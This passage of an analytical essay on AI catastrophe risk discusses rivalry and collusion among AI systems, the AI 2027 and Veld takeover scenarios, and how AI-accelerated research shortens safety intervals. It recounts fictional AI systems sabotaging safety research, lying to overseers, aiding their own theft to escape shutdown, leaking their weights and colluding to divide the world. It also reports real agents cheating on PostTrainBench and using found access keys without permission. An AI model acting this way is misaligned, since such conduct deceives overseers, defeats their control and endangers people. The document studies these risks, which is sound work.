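Rivalry between AI systems might also protect people. If no system is much stronger than the rest, none can take over without resistance from the others. A misaligned system would also have to hide from its rivals, which might understand its methods better than any person could and might gain by exposing it. Turchin and Denkenberger include such a balance among their peaceful alternatives to military AI and connect it with OpenAI's early idea that, with enough different systems, none would have an advantage.

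African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* makes a related argument about states. The United States used nuclear weapons only when no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union caught up, fear of mutual destruction restrained both countries and eventually led to treaties. On this view, the small gap between American and Chinese AI is good news, because neither country would accept rules that left the other dominant.

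Nuclear history only partly supports the idea that restraint depends on parity. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles in 1961, yet neither it nor the Soviet Union used them, so restraint evidently does not require parity. In most of the race models, two developers are also more tempted to cut safety when they are close in progress. Parity might make a treaty easier to negotiate but increase the danger before one is reached.

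A balance between AI systems protects people only if defenders can stop an attack. If one system helped someone release an engineered virus, a thousand well-behaved systems might be unable to protect people from it. A balance protects best against slow attempts to gain power, because other systems have time to notice and respond.

The systems might also collude. Several misaligned systems could each stay silent about the others because exposing one would make people search for the rest. Collusion would probably be easiest among copies of one model, since they would share the same faults and could predict each other's choices. The agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated even though OpenAI had meant them to work alone. But in Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. It had nothing to gain from approving the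 cheats, though, so the experiment did not test whether it would collude if it stood to benefit.

AI systems would have problems conspiring against people. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob can overpower him only if its members act together, and nobody wants to be among the first six. AI systems with very different designs might find it just as hard to coordinate. Uncertainty about each other's strength and distrust of each other's promises make war between AI systems more likely. They would also make it harder for the systems to conspire, especially if each expected to fight the others afterwards.

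Peace between AI systems could also be bad for people. In the bargaining model, a deal has to satisfy only those who could otherwise fight. If misaligned systems came to control most of the world's energy and computing power, they might divide these resources peacefully among themselves and leave people with very little.

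## Do the stages have to come in this order?

Two detailed scenarios include a peaceful division of this kind, in which AI systems strike a bargain that most people know nothing about. The scenarios are a useful check on the order of the stages because writing them required deciding month by month what would happen next. In both, the stages soon happen out of order. The theft of a model leads to hostilities before its developer has sold it to anyone, and in one scenario a late conflict causes new leaks.

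### A theft, a warning and a vote

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. By January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which it finds better training methods. Its safety team discovers that Agent-2 could probably survive outside the company by hacking into servers and installing copies of itself. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, but in February China uses an insider's credentials to steal the model's weights. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

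By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and also runs the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 has goals of its own and secretly sabotages research that might expose them. The evidence of this sabotage is circumstantial. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety problems, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do the work badly. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to go back to the previous model, but DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the warnings to the *New York Times*, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide what to do.

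*AI 2027* has two endings, and the committee's vote on Agent-4 is 6–4 in each. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. In 2028 the American and Chinese systems each persuade their own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries let AI run a military build-up. A year later the systems propose a peace treaty and jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them. Consensus-1 actually serves the two misaligned systems, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

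In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to reassess. Staff cut the links between copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. This is enough to justify shutting the model down. Its replacement speeds up research 20 times, against Agent-4's 70, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president restores the lead by making the other top American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent's system is misaligned but weaker than the American one, and it accepts a minority of the resources in space in return for peace. People survive, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI.

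In both endings of *AI 2027*, a contest takes place and ends with a deal. People survive only when one of the systems making the deal is on their side, and that depends on the vote. The decisive stage is therefore premature application inside the developer. The theft contributes by making the vote harder, since it shortens the American lead and adds to the competitive pressure, according to *AI 2027*'s own summary.

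### A one-month lead

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld changes two of the main assumptions: OpenBrain is only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. DeepCent starts more than six months behind.

| Date in the story | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January–April 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Distribution |
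| May–June | NeuroMorph sells Neuro-2, and a fault in its work for a hospital network kills four patients | Premature application |
| Early October | China steals Agent-4, with Agent-4's secret help | Distribution |
| Late October | The US shuts down Agent-4, and a copy in China sends itself to computers around the world | Contest and distribution |
| 5 November | Agent-4 leaks its own weights to the public | Distribution |
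| Mid to late November | More than a dozen countries begin using Agent-4, and many let it control weapons targeting | Premature application |
| 4 December | An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates | Contest |
| Later in December | Three AI systems agree to divide up space, and governments sign a treaty | Deal |

The companies release their new models in May because they need revenue and investment to keep buying computing power. When the hospital network asks Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication, the model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster. It knows that this could cause overdoses and does not tell the engineers.

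Agent-4 helps the Chinese thieves because it expects OpenBrain to shut it down. If it copied itself out without help, it would have little computing power, no allies and no excuse if caught. Letting a familiar enemy steal it gives it more computing power, allies and an excuse. DeepCent's own misaligned model then joins forces with it.

By December, Agent-4 and the Chinese system put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect the American system, Elara-3, to overtake them soon. They offer a settlement in which the Chinese system gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 and its human allies get a quarter. As in *AI 2027*, the systems design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. This gives them the binding promise that rivals in the bargaining model lacked. Until Consensus-1 is ready, governments have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI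 computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says Veld's story seems a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. But he takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in his group's role-playing exercises. Veld also considers a collapse into war plausible, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

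### How one stage can restart another

Models escape control four times in Veld's story. The first escape, the theft of Agent-2, is ordinary espionage, but the other three happen because Agent-4 is in conflict with the people trying to shut it down, so the contest causes distribution. The public leak then gives Agent-4 to governments that fear the United States and are desperate enough to trust it with weapons, which leads to a larger contest. The stages form a loop, with more armed participants each time.

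This loop only works if Agent-4 can predict its own shutdown, fool two governments and resist any attempt by its new owners to retrain it. But people could also create loops without a scheming AI. A state losing a contest might publish its best model to deny its rival an advantage, or share it with allies that have weaker security. A developer competing against a stolen copy of its own model may rush out a newer one, which thieves can then steal too.

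Even a sensible response to an accident can have this effect. After the hospital deaths, Congress requires the leading companies to give their models' weights to the Department of Energy for testing. This should improve oversight, but it also creates another place where someone could steal the weights.

A stage can also make later stages less likely. Veld argues that selling powerful models to the public probably reduces the risk of losing control of AI, because people see what the models can do and demand precautions. NeuroMorph responds to the deaths by raising the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. The deaths and rising unemployment also prepare the public and the government to act once the warnings about Agent-4 have leaked. The companies merge, and the government eventually devotes 20 per cent of the merged company's computing power to making AI safe,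 up from 3 per cent at OpenBrain.

If Veld is right, the release of Neuro-2 was premature but made catastrophe less likely, so it would not count as a stage. Veld's argument depends on the accident being small, visible and clearly the model's fault, because a subtle fault inside an AI company would alarm nobody.

Veld's hopeful mechanism also depends on people paying attention. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) names public concern about AI as the biggest predictive error so far in *AI 2027*, because the survey used to measure it showed no increase. The authors suspect that they chose a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier, but either way Veld's mechanism lacks firm support.

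### A disaster with no turning point

Both stories have a moment when a different decision might have saved everyone, or came close to doing so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a less orderly disaster in the 2025 essay *Catastrophe through Chaos*. Several companies and governments are under pressure at once, the evidence about whether their systems are safe is ambiguous, and nobody has time to think properly. Many people make mistakes, none of which would be fatal alone. The disaster that follows might be a war, a rogue AI or something else.

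The Hugging Face attack was somewhat like this, although it was not a catastrophe. OpenAI made several mistakes, and correcting any one of them might have prevented or shortened the attack, but none of them alone explains it.

Hobbhahn's picture is probably closer to how large accidents usually happen than a story in which a vote decides the outcome. But it is hard to test, because almost any disaster in a busy period would fit it. It also gives less guidance about what to fix. If every actor is short of time, slowing everything down may do more good than protecting any one stage.

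### Adding up the routes

Catastrophe could come about by several separate routes, so the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. The following numbers are invented to show the method.

Suppose uncontrolled distribution has a 50% chance of happening. Premature application has a 60% chance of happening if distribution has happened and a 40% chance if it has not. Premature application has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Otherwise, there is a 50% chance that a contest follows, and a contest has a 20% chance of being catastrophic.

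The chance of a route is the product of the chances of its steps. The 0.9 below is the chance that premature application does not cause a catastrophe by itself.

| Route to catastrophe | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution, then premature application, then a contest | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 2.7% |
| Distribution, then premature application | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 3.0% |
| Premature application, then a contest | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 1.8% |
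| Premature application only | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 2.0% |
| All routes | | 9.5% |

The full three-stage route accounts for less than a third of the risk, so someone who rejected it as far-fetched would still have most of the risk to deal with.

The example also shows why it is easy to overrate the value of blocking one stage. Distribution comes before 60 per cent of the catastrophes, which account for 5.7 of the 9.5 percentage points of risk. But preventing it entirely would lower the risk only to 7.6 per cent, a reduction of one fifth, because developers would often deploy too early anyway. Even that reduction depends on leaks causing some of the early deployment. If fierce rivalry caused both the leaks and the early deployment, preventing leaks would leave the risk at 9.5 per cent.

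Preventing every contest would lower the risk to 5 per cent. Preventing premature application would eliminate the risk, but only because a contest can't begin any other way in this example. In *AI 2027*, the theft leads straight to cyberattacks, so a more realistic calculation would need to include the chance that distribution leads directly to a contest.

Returning to an earlier stage raises the total chance of catastrophe. If every contest that does not end in catastrophe causes a new leak, the same chances apply again. The chance that a first contest occurs and does not end in catastrophe is 18 per cent, and the round that follows has an 11.4 per cent chance of catastrophe. One extra round raises the total from 9.5 to about 11.6 per cent, and unlimited rounds raise it to about 12.1 per cent. The increase is modest because many rounds end without a contest. It would be larger if each round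 also made the next contest more dangerous, as in Veld's story.

Nobody has good estimates of the real chances, but the calculation is still useful because it forces anyone who estimates the risk to specify which routes they include.

### What a story can show

Both scenarios are attempts at prediction, unlike *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which is a recommendation. Writing out a prediction in detail can expose gaps in an argument. For example, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 lets people switch it off too easily in the slowdown ending, a flaw that Veld's story corrects. He also had not thought carefully about what two misaligned systems would do if one country stole a model and gave it to its own AI to study.

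A scenario can show that a sequence is coherent and identify decisions that people should prepare for, but it cannot show how likely the sequence is, because its writers decide what happens. In Veld's story, Elaris makes a safe system partly because Veld is more optimistic about the problem than the rest of the group. The race ending of *AI 2027* was written first, and the hopeful one was harder to write because the writers had to steer the story towards a good outcome. This tells us something about their beliefs, but how hard an ending is to write is weak evidence of how likely it is.

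The similar endings of the two scenarios do not independently confirm each other either. Veld took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. Veld tried other endings, but they ran into problems. He does not know whether that reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues tested their ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people. This probably removed some implausible events, but the participants could not know how a superhuman system would behave. The team compares writing about such a system to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

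### The record so far

*AI 2027* gives dates, so we can compare its early predictions with events. The table draws on the group's own reviews, February's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and the summer update.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What the reviews found |
|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
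| The leader's American rivals are 3–9 months behind in late 2025 | 0–2 months behind |
| AI greatly speeds up coding in early 2026 | Very close |
| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly right |
| China brings its AI companies together in a national effort in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company is secure against criminal syndicates and insiders by mid-2026 | Doubtful |

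In February the group estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the summer it raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the measures and how it combined them. The forecasters graded their own work, which calls for some caution, but they published the predictions they got wrong. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff originally found the scenario far-fetched, also thinks many of the scenario's specific predictions now look close to reality.

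The closer race matters most for the order of the stages. Anthropic's lead of perhaps six weeks in November 2026 is closer to Veld's one month than to the three to nine months in *AI 2027*. Commercial pressure from other American companies is therefore likely to matter more than *AI 2027* suggests, and early release may come before any major theft.

Other events have no close match in the scenario. By December 2026, no leading developer had confirmed the theft of its current weights, and the known Chinese campaigns relied on distillation, which has no real role in either story. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, whereas Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is only shown, in early 2027, to be capable of hacking into outside servers.

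The warning signs in the story have a partial parallel in real events. In the story, the public learns that researchers are worried only through a leak. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, openly wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released a more capable flagship two months later. The release looks a little like the story's vote to continue, but Pachocki was warning about the whole industry's direction, while the fictional committee had evidence against a particular model.

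*AI 2027* has predicted the pace of progress well so far, but that does not confirm its sequence of stages, because the first theft in the scenario does not happen until February 2027. Its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. The later ones depend on guesses about spies, committees and the goals of future AI systems, which are hard to predict from past trends.

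The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the scenario's events, but their median estimates at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. Those estimates have since moved both later and earlier. The authors now mainly forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the summer, the authors calculated that progress at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace would reach this point in mid-2027, while Kokotajlo noted that a pace of 60 per cent would mean early 2028. These forecasts assume that no government slows AI down.

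In late November 2026, Kokotajlo debated the question with the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo thinks AI will more likely than not surpass every human expert before 2029, and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every expert by then at about 20 per cent and does not expect full automation of work until around 2040.

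The order of events depends less on the exact year than on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research. Veld kept the story in 2027 only to make it easier to compare with the original, and thinks much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035.

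## How could the time between stages shrink?

Three intervals determine how much time people have to respond. The first is the leader's lead over its closest rival. The second, the safety interval, runs from when a system can do consequential work to when its developer has good evidence that it is safe for that work. The third, the conflict interval, runs from a system's first serious use to a contest over it. AI that does AI research could greatly shorten the lead and the conflict interval. It would probably shorten the safety interval less, because some safety work has to wait for people or events.

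### A lead that runs out sooner

Suppose a leader stops improving its models in order to do safety work. It is G months ahead, counted in months of progress at the ordinary pace. If AI makes the rival's research r times as fast, the rival catches up in

G/r

months. AI speeds up only some of the leader's safety work. Let a be the number of months that the accelerable part would take at the ordinary pace, and h the number of months that nothing can hurry, such as watching how a system behaves in limited use. The safety work then takes

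h + a/r

months. The leader can finish in time only if r is no more than (G − a)/h.

The table uses invented values: G = 6, a = 3 and h = 2.

| Research speed (r) | Months until the rival catches up | Months of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

At the ordinary pace of progress, the leader can finish the work with a month to spare. At 1.5 times that pace, it would finish just in time, and at ten times, it would need a lead equal to 23 months of ordinary progress to finish.

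Automating more of the safety work helps only up to a point. Even if AI instantly did all the work it can speed up, the rival would arrive first once r passed 3, because the lead would then be shorter than h, the time the rest of the work takes. Without instant automation, cutting h from two months to one raises the highest r the leader can tolerate from 1.5 to 3.

### Who gets the faster research, and when

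The calculation assumes that the rival's research speeds up as soon as the leader pauses. If a developer's research speed depends on the quality of its own AI, the rival will stay slow until it has built AI comparable to the leader's, and the leader will have the full six months.

The leader could also use the faster research to widen its lead. If it works twice as fast for half a year while its rival continues at the ordinary pace, G grows from 6 to 12 months. Even if the rival then doubles its speed too, it needs six months to catch up, while the leader's safety work takes only 3.5. But the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a wider gap makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. A leader that is a year ahead has time to be cautious, but it may be more tempted to seek a decisive advantage.

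Theft removes this protection in two ways. It cuts G, and in the example any theft that saves the rival more than a month makes the lead too short even at the ordinary pace. If the stolen model is good at AI research, the theft also raises r immediately. A theft that cut G to 2 and doubled the rival's speed would leave the leader one month to do 3.5 months of work.

### Why safety evidence is slow to arrive

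In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives several reasons why safety work is hard to speed up. Like Karnofsky, he worries that a misaligned system might hide its faults, so developers can't just keep testing and fixing it. They may also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Each halt would use up some of their lead. Kokotajlo thinks a few months in total are probably not enough, and doubts that human researchers could finish the work even in a decade without help from AI.

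If trustworthy AI could do most of the safety research, then a is large and h may be small. But a developer first has to establish that the AI is trustworthy, and can't safely leave that job to the same AI.

Outside reviews of AI models can take months. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The review covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in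 more than seven months.

Better preparation could shorten such a review, but much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic was open to several interpretations, and people need time to debate them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ord points out that METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete relies on tasks that take people up to 16 hours, and METR says it cannot estimate anything longer. Building harder tests takes time, so h may grow as models improve.

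### From first use to conflict

Faster research could also leave rivals less time to settle a dispute peacefully. In the earlier bargaining example, the weaker side could accept its rival's chance of winning a war rising from 60 to 80 per cent in one period, but might fight to prevent a rise to 90 per cent. The length of a period depends on how long the two sides need to negotiate. If ordinary progress raises that chance by 20 points in one period, progress at 1.5 times the speed raises it by 30, to the level the weaker side might fight to prevent.

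Negotiation, like safety work, is hard to hurry because people will still think at their usual speed, even if AI assistants help them adapt faster, as Kokotajlo expects. If AI progress were ten times faster than usual, two governments that took 18 months to agree a treaty would be negotiating through 15 years' worth of progress, and the systems they had set out to limit would be obsolete long before they signed.

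William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. New weapons and new ways to seize power would arrive in quick succession, and each would require decisions that are hard to reverse. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Steven Veld's hopeful story, in which a few deaths at a hospital alert the public in time, depends on that chance.

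### What drives progress now

AI research can speed up progress only to the extent that research drives it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a figure outsiders have typically overestimated. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

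In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a given ability takes about a sixth as much computing power to reach as it did a year earlier. At that rate, six months of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 2.4. If research went twice as fast, the yearly gain would be 36-fold, and small groups could afford the computing power for dangerous abilities much sooner.

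Kaplan's account suggests that a lead consists largely of knowledge. This weakens the position of a leader that relies on owning the most chips, because knowledge can leak more easily than a data centre can be moved. It also means that AI researchers could speed up the main source of progress without waiting for new factories.

### How much faster research has become

The most detailed measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

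The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from every developer are included, the figure is 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

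In the invented example, the leader barely finishes in time at a speed of 1.4 and narrowly fails at 1.9, so even modest disagreements about r can matter.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, and people are still doing the research with a great deal of help from AI.

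A rival explanation is that developers found a better kind of model. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. It linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and improve two to three times as fast as other models. But the first reasoning models came out in autumn 2024, so METR's baseline already includes about a year of them, which limits how much of METR's result they can explain.

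The choice of models matters too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with the arrival of Mythos and no lasting change of pace. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, that reading no longer works. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

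METR measured only Anthropic, but r in the catch-up calculation is the speed of its rival. There is indirect evidence that rivals have sped up too. If Anthropic had made two years' progress in a year while OpenAI made one, Anthropic would have gained a year of ordinary progress on OpenAI. Yet on public tests in November, the two were only a few points apart. Anthropic may have started behind or may have much better models that it hasn't released, but the simplest explanation is that research has sped up at more than one company.

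### Ten times the labour, twice the progress

Doubling the pace of AI progress may take far more than twice the research labour. Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to four units a year and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress without more computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour.

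If algorithms were already contributing most of the progress, as Kaplan says, algorithmic progress needs to grow by a factor closer to two, which takes about four times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner and need more help to keep the same pace.

Anthropic's staff say that AI gives them a similar boost, about 12-fold, but the match is weak support for either number. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and its framing, and pointed out that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

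Experiments with software developers have become less informative as AI tools have improved. METR (2026) found that the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. When METR tried to measure newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably gained least from it. METR thinks the tools of early 2026 did speed developers up, but its data provide little evidence of how much.

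Under Cotra's distinction between labour and progress, safety work that needs thought more than computing power could speed up tenfold while overall progress only doubles. The leader's safety work in the example would then take 2.3 months, less than the three months the rival needs. But AI would have to be as useful for safety research as for making models more capable. That is doubtful, because it is easier to tell whether a model scores higher than whether it is hiding something.

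### AI that trains AI

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) directly tested AI agents on one part of AI research, post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The researchers gave each agent a small raw model, one powerful chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. Four models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent. The raw models scored 7.5 per cent, or 18.1 per cent if they saw a few worked examples first, while the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1 per cent. Progress was fast, though, since an Anthropic model from September 2025 had averaged only 9.9 per cent.

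AI agents sometimes do better than a model's developers at training it for a single skill. One agent trained a Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Google had to make its version good at many things, while the agent did not. The result therefore shows that agents can pursue a clear target, but it doesn't show that they can replace a research team.

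These scores date from March 2026, and both the models and the methods have since advanced. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that improved results by organising the agent's work, for example by keeping a record of which data had helped. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares such methods using the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore automate some AI research, whether or not a leading developer approves.

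Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Others found access keys and used them without permission. In the earlier hypothetical case, a model passes this kind of cheating on to its successor.

### Could the acceleration feed itself?

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would speed up the development of the next, so the time between stages would keep shrinking, not just shrink once as it would after a one-off doubling of speed. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

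In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops: AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or help build more chips. Software is the fastest of the three to change because it needs no new factories. Software improvements are also the easiest to hide, and would probably favour whichever company was already ahead. An explosion that depended on factories would take longer and involve more countries and companies.

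Economists' models show what the software loop requires. Let A be how efficiently AI uses computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. Ord explains that A then grows at a rate proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ (lambda) is how much additional researchers contribute, given that they may duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by 23 per cent. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling lowers the rate by 13 per cent, and the explosion dies out.

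In the first case, the equation implies that A reaches infinity at a definite date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for this extreme and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or chips.

Ord argues that the extreme case is harder to reach than such equations imply, because improvement comes in steps. A company has to design, train and test each model before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the first cycle took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years. But if no cycle can be shorter than three months, there can be at most four a year, and A stays finite however much each cycle adds.

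Ord thinks it plausible that progress will first speed up, as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off near some limit. This is still alarming. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no explosion would pack a decade of progress into each year.

A minimum time to produce each new generation of models only partly protects the intervals between stages. It limits how quickly a rival can produce its next model, but the leader's safety checks are part of the same cycle, and testing is an obvious thing to cut for a company that wants shorter cycles.

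### What could hold it back?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has made a good enough case for sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence. His reasons include that ideas get harder to find, that a process with many steps cannot go much faster than its slowest one, and that chips and energy have physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

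The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's first two objections are harder to answer. The equation includes the difficulty of finding ideas as β, but nobody knows its value well, and a small change in it can turn an explosion into a slowdown. Ord agrees that rough measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

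Experiments may be the slowest step. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that METR's finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The finding does not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so small experiments can't uncover them. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but still thinks it could go either way. In a bolder post, Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

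Work that AI does not speed up can be a bottleneck too. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers researchers whose coding suddenly becomes much faster. If half their time went to other work, and each project still needs as much of that work as before, even instant coding can at most double their output. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that checking whether each improvement is real takes more and more work. That could slow an explosion, but only if developers do the checking.

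These are good reasons to doubt that progress will accelerate without limit, but much weaker reasons to expect the intervals to stay as long as they are. Someone can accept most of Thorstad's argument and still expect leads to become too short to use. In the example, the leader runs out of time at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, and no plan works beyond three times. Even if computing power capped the speed-up at five times, the rival would catch up in 1.2 months, while the safety work would take 2.6 months.

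Institutions would slow some uses of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but not a company's own research. Their slowness may even make the problem worse, because regulators, courts and treaty negotiators do much of the work that can't be sped up.

A pause would not necessarily restore the old intervals either. Kokotajlo warns that if companies agreed to pause but kept building data centres, and the agreement later broke down, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The rival in the example would be no further behind than before, and r would be higher.

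## Which measures could interrupt the sequence?

A leader can try to interrupt the sequence on its own by pausing to do safety work while its rivals are still behind. This requires no treaty or new law. If the leader finishes in time, it never has to use a system for important work without good evidence that the system is safe. But somebody may steal the system during the pause, so a leader that doesn't secure its model weights risks replacing premature application with uncontrolled distribution.

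The time available depends on who else cooperates. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each needing less political support than the one before.

| Plan | Who supports it | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through a strong agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company alone | 2–9 months |
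| D | A small team inside a company | Very little, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

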